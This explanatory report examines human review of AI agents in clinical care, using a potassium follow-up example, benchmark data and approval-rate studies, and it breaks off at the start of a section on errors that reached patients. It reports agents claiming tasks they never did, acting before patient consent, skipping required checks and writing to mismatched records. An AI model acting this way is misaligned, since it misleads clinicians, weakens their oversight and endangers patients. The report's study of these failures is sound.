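# Human Review of AI Agents in Clinical Care and the Case for Mandatory Review Before Consequential Actions

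## What is an agentic clinical workflow, and where do people check it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and uses software tools to act as well as answer questions. In clinical care, the goal might be to follow up a blood test or renew a prescription, and most of the tools are connections to the electronic health record, the database that holds a patient's results, medicines, notes and orders. An agentic clinical workflow is a clinical task in which an agent carries out two or more linked steps, such as reading a record and then preparing an order. Until recently, a person performed, or at least looked at, nearly every step. An agent can complete them all without stopping, so hospitals and regulators now have to decide which steps a person should still check, and whether to check them before or after they take effect.

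### How an agent differs from older software

A chatbot answers a question with text, and nothing further happens unless a person acts on it. An agent can take further steps itself. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) give an example in *AI agents in clinical practice*. An earlier AI tool could give the user a list of contacts, whereas an agent retrieves the contacts, calls the clinics and checks the user's calendar for a free slot. Both products may use the same language model. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic AI in medicine* that the model provides the ability to understand and write language, and the agentic system organises that ability into a workflow that can call tools and respond to the results.

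Hospitals have also long used clinical decision support, the alerts, reminders and guideline prompts that appear while a doctor works in the record. The oldest of these systems follow fixed rules, such as showing a warning if a patient's potassium is above a threshold and the patient takes a certain drug. Later ones learned from data and produce a prediction or risk score. Dinc and Ardic (2026) point out in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* that most of these stop after a single step and leave the rest to the clinician. An agent, by contrast, plans a sequence of steps, carries them out with tools, checks the results and adjusts. In a separate review, Ardic (2026) adds that human oversight is a safeguard for deployment, not part of what makes a system an agent. An agent therefore pauses for a person only if someone builds that in.

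### Reading and writing the record

Most agents reach the record through FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data that the big record vendors support. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test environment for such agents, has a typical set-up in which the agent sends GET requests to fetch laboratory results, medication orders, past procedures and clinical notes, and POST requests to create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. The environment in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) separates reading from writing more sharply, with nine tools that can only read the record and three that simulate writing to it. Only writing changes the record, and a pharmacist, a laboratory or a patient may then act on what was written.

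Test scores only partly show how well agents handle writes. MedAgentBench, a widely used test, has 300 tasks in ten families, and *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) counts five families that can involve a write. In three of those, the right action depends on a laboratory value or its age. With revised tools and instructions, an agent running on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, reached 91% success. But the benchmark does not send the agent's orders to its record server. It checks that each order is in a readable format and returns a success message, so the orders have no consequences in the test.

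### Held orders

An order is an instruction in the record to give a drug, run a test or arrange a service. A held order has been fully prepared by a person or software but has no effect until a clinician signs it. Held orders predate AI agents. In Epic, the record system with the largest share of US hospitals, staff have long "pended" orders for doctors. Deen (2023) announced a version at the University of North Carolina in which research coordinators prepare an order, the investigator gets an inbox message, and no one can act on the order until it is signed. According to Oracle's *Sign an Individual Order*, an order in Oracle's record system stays in a "Needs Attention" panel until the clinician selects "Sign", and then joins the patient's other orders.

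The technical difference between a held order and a released one is largely a status code. HL7's *MedicationRequest Status Codes* (2025), from the body that maintains FHIR, gives the code "draft" to a request that is not yet actionable, for instance because it still requires sign-off, and "active" to one that is. A held order, in the sense used here, is a draft. (The code "on-hold" refers to a temporary halt to the actions an order implies.) An order can start as a draft and become active later, but HL7's *Clinical Order Workflows* also allows a system to create it as active from the start. An agent that can prepare a held order is therefore technically close to one that can release it, and they differ mainly in the permissions the hospital grants.

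### The potassium example

We use one example throughout. A patient with heart failure takes spironolactone, a drug that makes the kidneys hold on to potassium. A routine blood test shows a potassium of 5.8 mmol/L, where the usual upper limit is about 5. High potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally, so the result needs follow-up soon. But it may be false, because blood cells that break in the sample tube leak potassium, and cutting a heart failure drug unnecessarily can also harm the patient. The clinic uses an agent to follow up such results in six steps.

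| Step | What the agent does | What changes outside the software | Consequential action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the potassium result | Nothing | No |
| 2 | Checks the patient's medicines and history, including kidney function | Nothing | No |
| 3 | Decides on a change, here to halve the spironolactone | Nothing yet | No, though everything after it depends on it |
| 4 | Enters the change | The patient's treatment | Yes |
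| 5 | Orders a repeat test and messages the patient | The patient may act on the message within minutes | Yes |
| 6 | Closes the task | The result leaves the clinician's list of open work | Yes |

A consequential action is a step that can change a patient's care or is hard to undo. Entering the new dose qualifies if the order takes effect immediately. If the agent files it as a held order, releasing the order is the consequential action. The message qualifies because a correction sent even an hour later may arrive after the patient has skipped a tablet. The repeat test is the least serious of these steps, involving a needle stick and a bill, but its date also determines how long a wrong dose can continue before anyone finds out.

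Closing the task takes the result off the open list, where a clinician would eventually have come across it. The step looks clerical and is technically the easiest to reverse, since one click reopens the task, but nobody has a reason to reopen it. The next prompt to look at the result may be the repeat test, if the agent ordered one for the right day, or the patient's symptoms.

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes closer review where harm would be severe, irreversible or fast, or where the evidence is uncertain or conflicting. By that standard, the dose change needs closer review than the test. Dinc and Ardic take a similar approach with a hypothetical agent that monitors patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on regular blood tests. The agent follows the results, looks for causes such as missed doses or a new medicine, and sends alerts according to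 urgency, but a human must consent before any dose changes. In the potassium case, that consent would come between steps 3 and 4.

### The checks that already exist

A hospital drug order normally passes through three people. The prescriber signs it, and some orders need a second signature. In Connect Care, the record system of the Canadian province of Alberta, this applies to certain trainee and high-risk orders. A pharmacist then verifies the order, and the record tracks its status. *Orders Tab Organization*, a manual page from Prince Edward Island's health service, Health PEI, describes one icon for orders awaiting a pharmacist's review and another for orders a pharmacist has rejected. Finally, a nurse checks the patient, drug and dose at the bedside before giving the drug.

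Medicine built these checks on the assumption that a person wrote the order, but what a signature means has been unclear for some time. Victoroff (2012), in *Electronic health records*, observed that people expect an electronic signature to verify identity, attest to content and authorise action all at once, and that these meanings blur once software fills in fields by itself. Signing has also become quicker. In *Protocol to evaluate sequential electronic health record-based strategies to increase genetic testing*, researchers prepare referrals to a genetic counsellor, which clinicians can sign from the inbox without opening each patient's encounter. Clinicians have to give a reason only if they decline. That design may be sensible for a referral that too few patients get, but it would make clinicians more likely to approve a dose change that software worked out alone.

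Not all three checks apply in the potassium example. The patient is at home, so no nurse checks the dose before the patient takes it. If the new dose is half of a tablet the patient already has, the pharmacy may have nothing to dispense and the pharmacist nothing to verify. Nobody is assigned to check the message or the closing of the task. The prescriber's signature, on the dose and probably on the repeat test, would then be the only established check.

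### Four ways to arrange review

*Review before action* means that a person checks the case before the action takes effect. For example, the agent prepares the lower dose as a held order, and a clinician signs, changes or rejects it. A workflow has a mandatory review point if the software cannot continue until an authorised person has decided on that particular case.

*Review after action* means a person checks every case, but only after the action has taken effect. For example, the agent halves a dose and messages the patient on Monday evening, and a clinician reviews Monday's cases on Tuesday. The clinician can still catch an error, but by then the patient has had the wrong instructions overnight.

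Under *sampled review*, a person checks only a share of completed cases, perhaps one in twenty. The clinic can use these checks to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, but they don't catch mistakes in the other cases.

The remaining arrangement is *escalation only*. The agent passes a case to a person only when a rule requires it or the agent is uncertain, for example when the potassium is above 6 or a kidney test is missing. Every other case runs to the end without human review. Because the software determines which cases people see, nobody reviews a case that it gets wrong with confidence and that triggers no rule.

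One workflow can mix these arrangements. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale of clinical autonomy based on whether a person authorises the particular case. They apply it to each action within its workflow, not to the product as a whole. The potassium agent could wait for a signature on the dose and book the repeat test under sampled review. Arrangements can also change over time. In Utah's prescribing pilots, doctors were reviewing every AI refill order, but the company expected to drop that step soon, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

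### What agents do in late 2026

Most clinical agents now in use do paperwork. HLTH (2026) reported in July that the first agents health systems built on Epic's Agent Factory, a no-code platform for building custom agents, automate administrative tasks. Epic plans to release the platform widely in 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

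The large vendors still require a physician's sign-off when their agents' work comes close to treatment. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* reported that Oracle's agent listens to the visit and drafts orders for the physician to approve. Epic's charting tool drafts the note and queues orders, and Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM* described the company's plan for a "shopping cart" of orders that the doctor reviews and signs at the end of the visit.

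Review of scheduling is looser. Epic's *Newsweek Explores Agentic AI in Healthcare* lists agents that check in with patients after missed appointments and schedule laboratory work. In TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, Epic's chief medical officer, Jackie Gerhart, describes a tool that reads a chest X-ray report, puts an incidental finding into the patient's record and schedules the follow-up appointment. That is already a short agentic workflow, and missing such a finding can mean missing a cancer. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that in October Epic enabled its agents to perform tasks in other companies' applications.

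Health systems differ in how they use AI to communicate with patients. Clinicians at Washington University in St. Louis and its hospital partner BJC receive more than 5 million patient messages a year. AI drafts replies, but WashU IT says that it never sends them and that a member of the care team reviews every draft. Epic's Ask Emmie converses with patients about their health questions, using their own records as context. Sutter Health was the first to turn it on, in March, and other health systems have since adopted it. Under WashU's policy, a person would have to approve step 5 of the potassium example. Ask Emmie already gives patients information about their health in real time, though answering a question is a smaller step than announcing a new dose.

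The evidence for these workflows is limited. Xu and colleagues graded 29 agents, including some for research or hospital logistics, and found that 20 had no peer-reviewed evaluation. None had reached the tier that requires a prospective study of clinical impact.

In newer products, clinicians also sign off later in the work. Heidi, a company that began with software for writing up visits, launched agents in October that plan a task, work across a practice's calendar, record system and inbox, and present finished drafts for sign-off, with no prompting in between. Clinicians can save such a task as a "Routine", which the company says runs on a schedule across entire patient panels, as reported in *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026). The clinician still signs off on a Routine's work, but for many patients at a time.

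## Why do people review less when an agent takes several steps?

A clinician who follows up the potassium result by hand checks a good deal without meaning to. While looking up the kidney function, the clinician may notice a laboratory comment that blood cells in the sample had broken. No policy lists this as a review. When an agent opens the chart instead, the clinician doesn't see the comment, so people look at the case less often even if the clinic never decided to reduce oversight.

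### Counting reviews in the potassium example

The six steps contain four consequential actions, counting the repeat test and the message in step 5 separately. So 100 such results produce 400 consequential actions. In the last row of the table, the agent escalates one case in ten, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Arrangement | Human decisions per 100 patients | Consequential actions | Decisions per consequential action |
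|---|---|---|---|
| One decision per step | 600 | 400 | 1.5 |
| One approval at the end | 100 | 400 | 0.25 |
| Escalation only | 10 | 400 | 0.025 |

With one decision per step, a person has read the result, checked the history and chosen the dose before anyone enters it. With one approval at the end, a single decision covers all four actions. Under escalation only, the ratio of human decisions to actions is sixty times lower than in the first row, and even that average overstates the review most patients get, because 90 of the 100 get no human decision. Batches also lower the ratio, since a clinician who signs off twenty finished cases together makes one decision for eighty actions.

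The ratio counts decisions but doesn't measure how much attention each one gets. A doctor who spends five minutes on one approval may well check more than a doctor who clicks through six prompts. The value of the single approval depends on what the doctor sees and whether the actions have already happened.

### Why the count falls

Agents are normally designed to merge the approvals for several steps into one. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation at the end as the dominant strategy in current systems, meaning that the agent runs from start to finish and the user inspects only the final result. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a similar design in medical research. A system called AMIE interviews patient actors without giving them individual medical advice, then writes a note for a primary care physician to review later.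 The physician must authorise the clinical decision before it is acted on, but that one authorisation covers a whole consultation the physician did not attend.

The approver also tends to see a summary instead of the steps. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that a concise result can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred, and that the system that acted may also write the explanation used to justify the action. In the potassium case, the summary might read "Potassium 5.8, spironolactone halved, repeat test Thursday, patient informed". This could all be true, but the clinician would not learn from it that the agent never opened the laboratory's comment on the sample.

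Showing the raw steps does not necessarily help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A clinician looking at the raw request an agent sends to the record would have much the same difficulty seeing its effect.

Review can also come too late. If the agent writes live orders and sends the message as it goes, a sign-off after step 6 comes after the agent has already acted. The table doesn't show this difference because the ratio is 0.25 whether the sign-off comes before or after the actions.

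Finally, the time an agent saves is the time the case would have taken by hand minus the time spent reviewing it. Suppose the six steps take a clinician six minutes. Checking each one for forty seconds takes four minutes and saves two, whereas a single thirty-second approval saves five and a half. The more carefully people review, the less the clinic gains from the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, one interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

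### Overnight summaries at Stanford

Stanford researchers built MedAgentBrief, an agent that drafts the account of a patient's hospital stay for the discharge summary, which tells the patient's other doctors what happened. They tested it in ordinary hospital work, using a process with many steps and one review at the end. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that the pilot ran for ten weeks from August 2025 on a 24-bed unit with 11 physicians, who received the drafts by email each morning and could ignore them.

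*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a workflow in which a language model writes a first draft from the admission note and the latest progress note. The model then goes through the remaining progress notes in order, adding what matters from each and tagging the source. A last stage checks for unsupported claims and turns the tags into citations. For a patient with eight progress notes, that makes about ten steps before the email arrives and a doctor reads anything.

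The agent produced 1,274 drafts covering 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 57% of those discharges. They gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented facts in two. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the omissions included plans for stable chronic conditions and doubts about the diagnosis. Physicians judged that 88 of the 100 drafts had no potential for harm even unedited, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. That draft mentioned a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had finished treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers concluded that the draft posed no risk.

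According to the record system's logs, the physicians saved at most 2.9 minutes per summary (from 10.7 minutes down to 7.8), and the difference was not statistically significant. They thought they were saving more than ten minutes. Two of the seven doctors with earlier data for comparison became slower. Burnout scores fell, which the researchers explain by saying that correcting a draft feels like less effort than writing one. Most of the time once spent writing seems to have gone into checking, as one would expect if the doctors were reading the drafts properly.

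These are close to the best conditions for a single review at the end. Each run produced one document, and a doctor who had usually been treating the patient decided whether to use it before it had any effect. But the error figures include only what physicians noticed and reported. April Liang, a hospital physician and one of the researchers, found the drafts most helpful for complex patients she met shortly before discharge. Doctors are presumably also least able to tell what a draft has left out for these patients.

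### Where the checking goes

Shi and DiFranzo argue that when people stop watching each step, checking moves to other times and other people. Before a run, someone has to decide what the agent may do and which actions need confirmation. During the run, the system must keep enough evidence for a person to notice a problem and step in. Afterwards, someone has to validate the result and repair any damage. If there is a dispute, the organisation must produce its evidence and hear the complaint.

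In the potassium example, the committee that tells the agent to escalate above 6 has in effect decided in advance about every patient at 5.8. Some of the review work also shifts to the clinician who reads Monday's cases on Tuesday, and some to the patient who phones because the new dose contradicts what the cardiologist said last week. Of the three, the patient has the least information. Shi and DiFranzo object most to this last kind of shift. They argue that the operator keeps the efficiency gain while users and other affected people bear the burden of proving that something went wrong.

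Their evidence is an audit of 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers and none chosen for being clinical. Of these, 40 made clear which tools the agent could use, six made clear where the checkpoints were, and two made clear how an action could be undone or repaired. One person coded the documents, and the authors note that the agents may have controls that were not disclosed. The audit therefore shows that outsiders can rarely find out where the checks are, but it does not measure whether anyone does the displaced work.

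The need to check an agent's work remains, but people can stop checking. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% of respondents said they check the result once the agent has finished. In answer to another question, 73.9% said they manually review the agent's changes, which still leaves about a quarter who do not.

### How often users approve automatically

The best data on approval habits come from programming, where agents have been used heavily for the longest time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

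Data from other companies' software built on Anthropic's models are closer to the potassium count. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It adds that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who delegate more anyway.

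Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and bypassing the prompts from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions. The company then made an automated check the default instead of approval for each action, citing its own tests, in which the check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic published these figures to justify that change, but independent work is consistent with them. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. Among the 290 file-handling reports, 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

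Some of the data show people continuing to oversee agents. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new ones, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections presumably reflect a different preference rather than an error. Still, the gap suggests that people think harder about one meaningful decision than about a long series of small ones. A clinician might therefore review more carefully if shown the whole proposal once, after step 3 and before anything has happened, than if prompted six times.

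Neither habit will necessarily carry over to the clinic. Someone has to be watching an agent to interrupt it, and a clinician with a full list of patients will not watch software work through blood results. Programmers can often undo a bad change by restoring an earlier version of their files. Doctors usually cannot remove a hospital's signature requirement the way programmers can switch the prompts off, so as their trust grew they would more likely sign faster.

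### How closely people supervise clinical agents now

There is good evidence that clinical agents had not reached this point by late 2025. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States who build, introduce or use healthcare AI. Nearly all said that deployed systems need continuing human oversight. One called them "0% autonomous" and said there was always a physician in the loop. Another described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implants that treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. The assistant cuts the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect.

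Vendors advertise autonomous clinical reasoning, but the study's interviewees described tightly limited assistants, and several thought "agentic" was mostly a sales term. On this evidence, agents are probably not treating patients unsupervised in most hospitals, even if product announcements give that impression.

The sample was small, leaned towards academic centres and technology companies, and included few frontline clinicians. The researchers relied on what people told them and did not observe the work. The interviews ended in December 2025, and practice may have changed since. Some administrative agents already finish cases without a person. Xu and colleagues cite one vendor's claim that its software automatically approves 90% of the requests it receives for prior authorisation, which is an insurer's advance agreement to a treatment.

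The interviews also mostly leave open how many actions each decision should cover. "A physician in the loop" means that somebody decides, but it doesn't specify that number or how much of the work the person saw. The Stanford pilot and a clinic that signs off twenty potassium cases at a time would both fit the description. Interviewees named liability as a main reason for keeping a person involved. Liability strongly supports keeping a signature on every case but gives little reason to keep separate decisions on the dose, the message and the closing of the task.

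## How does an error pass through several actions unseen?

If a reviewer approves the dose, the message and the closing of the task with one signature, a mistake the agent made while reading the chart can affect all three. An agent works in a loop where each step's result becomes part of the next step's input. Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, note that this loop makes multi-step work possible but also lets errors cascade into later steps.

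Suppose the potassium agent mistakes last year's kidney test for the current one. It halves the dose of a drug it should have stopped, tells the patient to keep taking it, and books the repeat test too late. Each step would be reasonable if the old result were current, so none of them looks odd on its own.

### The arithmetic

If each of the six steps is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, meaning that an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the chance that a whole run is right is 0.98⁶, or about 0.886. About 11% of runs therefore contain at least one error, even though each step fails only 2% of the time. On average, 1,000 runs contain 120 errors (1,000 × 6 × 0.02), spread over about 114 runs because a few runs contain more than one.

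The example now adds a reviewer with a catch rate of 60%, meaning that the reviewer finds and corrects 60% of the errors they are shown. Both percentages are illustrative, and the table assumes that every error leads to a wrong action unless someone catches it in time.

| When the reviewer looks (per 1,000 runs) | Errors caught before they take effect | Errors caught afterwards | Errors never caught |
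|---|---|---|---|
| After step 6, with every action already live | 0 | 72 | 48 |
| Between steps 3 and 4, before the medicine change | 36 | 0 | 84 |
| At both points | 36 | 50 | 34 |
| After step 6, with every action held as a draft | 72 | 0 | 48 |

A review at the end of a live run finds 72 of the 120 errors, but all 120 have already taken effect. A review before the medicine change stops 36 errors, so only 84 take effect. Nobody finds those 84, because the reviewer misses 24 and never sees the 60 that arise later, in entering the dose, ordering the test, writing the message and closing the task. Moving the review earlier therefore protects more patients from wrong actions but leaves more errors undiscovered (84 rather than 48).

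Reviewing at both points helps, although 50 is probably too high because it assumes that a clinician who missed a wrong dose on Monday still has a 60% chance of noticing it on Tuesday.

On these numbers, the fewest errors take effect if the agent drafts every action and releases none until a clinician has seen them all. This review still doesn't catch errors that occur on release, such as an order that never reaches the laboratory.

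### When errors are not independent

Errors tend to cluster in the harder charts. If each of the six steps has a 2% error rate, the share of runs containing an error could range from 2%, if all six steps always fail together, to 12%, if no run contains more than one error.

*PhysicianBench* gives some evidence that failures cluster on particular tasks. Its best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the 100 tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. If every task were equally hard, it would have succeeded three times in a row on only about 10%. Clustering makes escalation more attractive if a rule or the agent can recognise the hard charts in advance.

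The same test suggests that 98% is a reasonable figure. GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task, and if each call were right 98% of the time, all 42 would be right in 43% of tasks. The comparison is loose, since some calls don't matter and a task can also fail because of an error in the written note.

Errors can also cascade. If the 98% accuracy per step holds only until the first error, and every later step then goes wrong, the number of runs with an error stays at 114 per 1,000, but the number of wrong steps rises from 120 to about 406. *PhysicianBench* compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 and traced most failures in the written notes to mistakes made earlier in the task. Cascading errors strengthen the case for early review, because one correction before step 4 can prevent errors in the dose, the message and the date of the repeat test.

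The reviewer's errors can also depend on the agent's. If the agent relies on last year's kidney result and the approval screen shows it without its date, reviewers will almost never catch that error, whatever their average catch rate is.

If the agent noticed and repaired half of its errors, about 59 runs in 1,000 would contain an uncorrected error, instead of 114. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents recover when tools in a simulated record return faults such as an outdated result, another patient's data or a timeout. On tasks that the agents could otherwise solve, they failed in 32% to 68% of the runs with such a fault, depending on the model.

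Instructing the agent to check the patient's identity, the evidence and the outcome of each write had mixed effects. One model's success rate under faults rose from 49% to 60%, while another's stayed at about 70%. A separate software layer that fetched the data again and verified it raised their success rates to 79% and 92%. But this layer failed every time the record was slow to display a new order, and with some of the weakest models it increased the number of forbidden changes to the record. All the models were small and open, and larger models may recover better. Still, on this evidence a clinic should rely more on checks written into the software than on instructions to the agent.

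### The main kinds of failure

An agent that opens the wrong patient's chart can still do every other step correctly. For *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) copied correct agent runs on tasks mostly from *MedAgentBench* (2025) and planted one error in each copy, producing 416 faulty runs of eight kinds. In half of the 60 wrong-patient runs, the agent's final answer was the same as in the correct run. Zhan and colleagues cite experiments by Klang and colleagues (2026) in which agents kept writing to a record even though the patient's identity details did not match.

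Identity errors can enter the record before an agent reads it. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes from three AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write it up, and found about 49 distinct cases of invented identity across 34 consultations. One scribe described a patient who had given his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". The scribes had no access to patient records, and a product connected to those records would not have to guess a patient's name or sex.

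Later steps may also treat stale or false data as fact. In *EHR-MCP* (2025), GPT-4.1 retrieved information from an electronic health record almost perfectly when one lookup was enough, but it made mistakes identifying the latest entry in a patient's antibiotic history. A search can also fail without warning. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) explains that one badly formed search term can return an empty result, from which an agent might conclude that the patient has never had a kidney test.

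In a more dangerous example from the scribe notes, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer when asked about allergies, and the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. An agent that read this note later would have no reason to doubt it and might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

Agents sometimes skip a confirmation or a required check. In 38 of her faulty runs, Ghafouri deleted the laboratory lookup that should come before an order and left the order in place. The final answer stayed the same, and the benchmark's own grading program passed all 38. The same failure occurred in nine of 587 unaltered runs that the grader had passed, where the agent rightly placed no order but had never fetched the result that would justify the decision. The potassium agent could likewise choose the right dose by luck without checking kidney function, and its good outcomes would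 not reveal the skipped check.

An error can also pass unseen when nobody checks a tool's result. *Same Patient, Different Order* describes a test environment that reported success for orders sent to an address that the record server would have rejected. Conversely, if the server saves an order but the confirmation gets lost, the agent receives only a timeout. Retrying can then create a duplicate prescription, which could double a dose. Zhan and colleagues found that a simple rule to retry after a timeout created 51 duplicate entries in 60 such tests with one model.

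Finally, agents report tasks as done that they have not done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured this in tests outside medicine. In customer-service simulations where only the agent could act on the system, the agent claimed success in 45% to 48% of the tasks it failed. In a telecom simulation where the customer could also act on the system, the figure was 3%. The rate depends heavily on the setting, so these figures are not a reliable guide to the rate in a clinic.

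This behaviour occurs in clinical tests. In the comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, most failures to act were cases where the agent wrote the correct action in the note but never created the order. In the potassium case, the agent would write "repeat test Thursday" in the note, then close the task without ordering the test.

One successful trial of a case doesn't rule these failures out, because an agent may act differently the next time. *Same Patient, Different Order* ran each task five times with identical inputs. With some randomness allowed, one 8-billion-parameter model's orders varied between runs in all 43 tasks that produced orders, and in 28 of those tasks the code, value or dose differed. With almost no randomness, the clinical content stayed the same, though some orders still went to different places. These were small, compressed models, so the result shows that the problem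 exists but not how common it is in commercial products.

### What the reviewer can see

Ghafouri used six AI models as reviewers, so her detection rates are weak evidence about clinicians. But she also points out that a reviewer cannot tell a faulty run from a correct one if the error changes nothing the reviewer sees. This follows logically, so it applies to people too. The AI reviewers flagged 56% of the correct runs when they saw only the final answer, and they flagged faulty runs no more often than correct ones if the error had left the answer unchanged.

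When reviewers saw the full run, including what the record actually returned, they flagged faulty runs 75 percentage points more often than the correct originals. Showing them the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result, and it made them worse at noticing values that the agent had misreported. Some reviewers noticed an error and passed the run anyway. In a sample of 40 runs judged safe, reviewers acknowledged in nine explanations that the reported value contradicted the record.

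A simple rule-based checker found every skipped laboratory check but none of the wrong test or drug codes, which the AI reviewers nearly always caught. Together, the checker and a majority of the AI reviewers found 97% of the planted errors. For the potassium agent, this suggests that a rule should verify that a recent kidney test exists, and that the clinician should see the test itself, with its date, rather than only the agent's account of it.

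### Scores on short and long tasks

*MedAgentBench* appeared in early 2025, with tasks written by clinicians and the records of 100 patients. Of the 12 models originally tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did best, completing 69.67% of the tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that a later version of the agent reached 91% with GPT-4.1, then 98% once it had a memory component.

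Most of those tasks involve a single lookup or order. Scores are much lower on newer tests that require a model to get several things right, even with stronger models. *KlinikeBench* (2026) counts a case as passed only if the diagnosis is correct, the clinical actions are complete and the model has asked every required question. Claude Opus 5 passed 29.4% of the 333 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28.8% and GPT-6 Astra passed 24.3%.

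Results also vary by type of task. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed nine of ten pathology tasks, but no model passed more than three of ten CT scan tasks.

These scores overstate the agents' danger, because an agent can fail a strict test by leaving something out of a sound plan. *PhysicianBench* found few outright wrong conclusions from either of the two models it compared closely. More often, the agent left out a required detail such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. In the potassium case, though, leaving out the repeat test would be a serious error.

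### Agents that deal with patients directly

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), published in July by a team at Amazon, provides the most detailed evidence on booking, prescribing and messaging. The team generated 1,200 synthetic patients, two-thirds of them with several illnesses or many medicines. A language model played each patient and made requests to the agent in conversation. The agent had 15 tools for appointments, prescriptions, telehealth and the patient's profile. The simulated system saved each change, so a booked slot was no longer free.

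The researchers ran ten models through all 1,200 cases, with the same instructions and tools. Two AI judges then scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, using 102 criteria written with clinicians. The judges could see whether the agent had booked an appointment or only claimed to. An average score of 3, meaning "adequate", counted as a pass.

| Model | Workflow accuracy, % passed | Clinical safety, % passed | Triage, % passed |
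|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98 | 98 | 88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 99 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 98 | 86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98 | 98 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89 | 91 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95 | 94 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93 | 91 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 80 | 46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58 | 56 | 32 |

Workflow accuracy measures whether the agent used the right details, obtained the patient's agreement, carried out the action and reported it correctly. Pass rates ranged from 58% to 98%. Agents running on the two Qwen models often reported booking appointments or submitting refills when they had called no tool. Weaker agents also acted before the patient had agreed, and one simulated patient replied, "Wait, did you actually send that?" GPT-OSS-120B, though also weaker, rarely made up a completed task and usually offered the patient a workaround.

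The strongest agents did not claim to have completed tasks they hadn't done. Their remaining failures came from skipping confirmations and not checking tool results against the request. Some agents running on Claude models repeatedly told patients that an appointment was on July 2 when the system had booked July 3. Many of these conversations still passed, because the wrong date only kept an otherwise good score below "excellent". A 98% pass rate can therefore include conversations with errors that would send a patient in on the wrong day.

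Even the best models did worst at triage, judging how urgently a patient needs care. All the agents reliably escalated obvious emergencies. They did worse when a patient with several illnesses asked for something routine, such as a refill, sometimes processing the request without asking about symptoms. An escalation rule based on alarming words would miss the same patients.

The scores warrant caution because the patients were synthetic and the two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also the two top-ranked models in the test. Eight clinicians checked 75 conversations, and the judges' scores came within one point of theirs in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the dimension. The judges were stricter than the clinicians on safety, workflow and triage, so they do not seem to have been lenient overall, though they may still have somewhat favoured their own conversations. The team also found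 that adding more clinical screening and safety rules to an agent's instructions raised its scores to nearly 99% on every dimension without a change of model, so part of the gap is due to how developers set up the agent.

### Errors that reached patients

In two cases from England, an AI error in a medical document reached a patient. The tools involved were not agents and only wrote text, but other people or systems acted on the errors.

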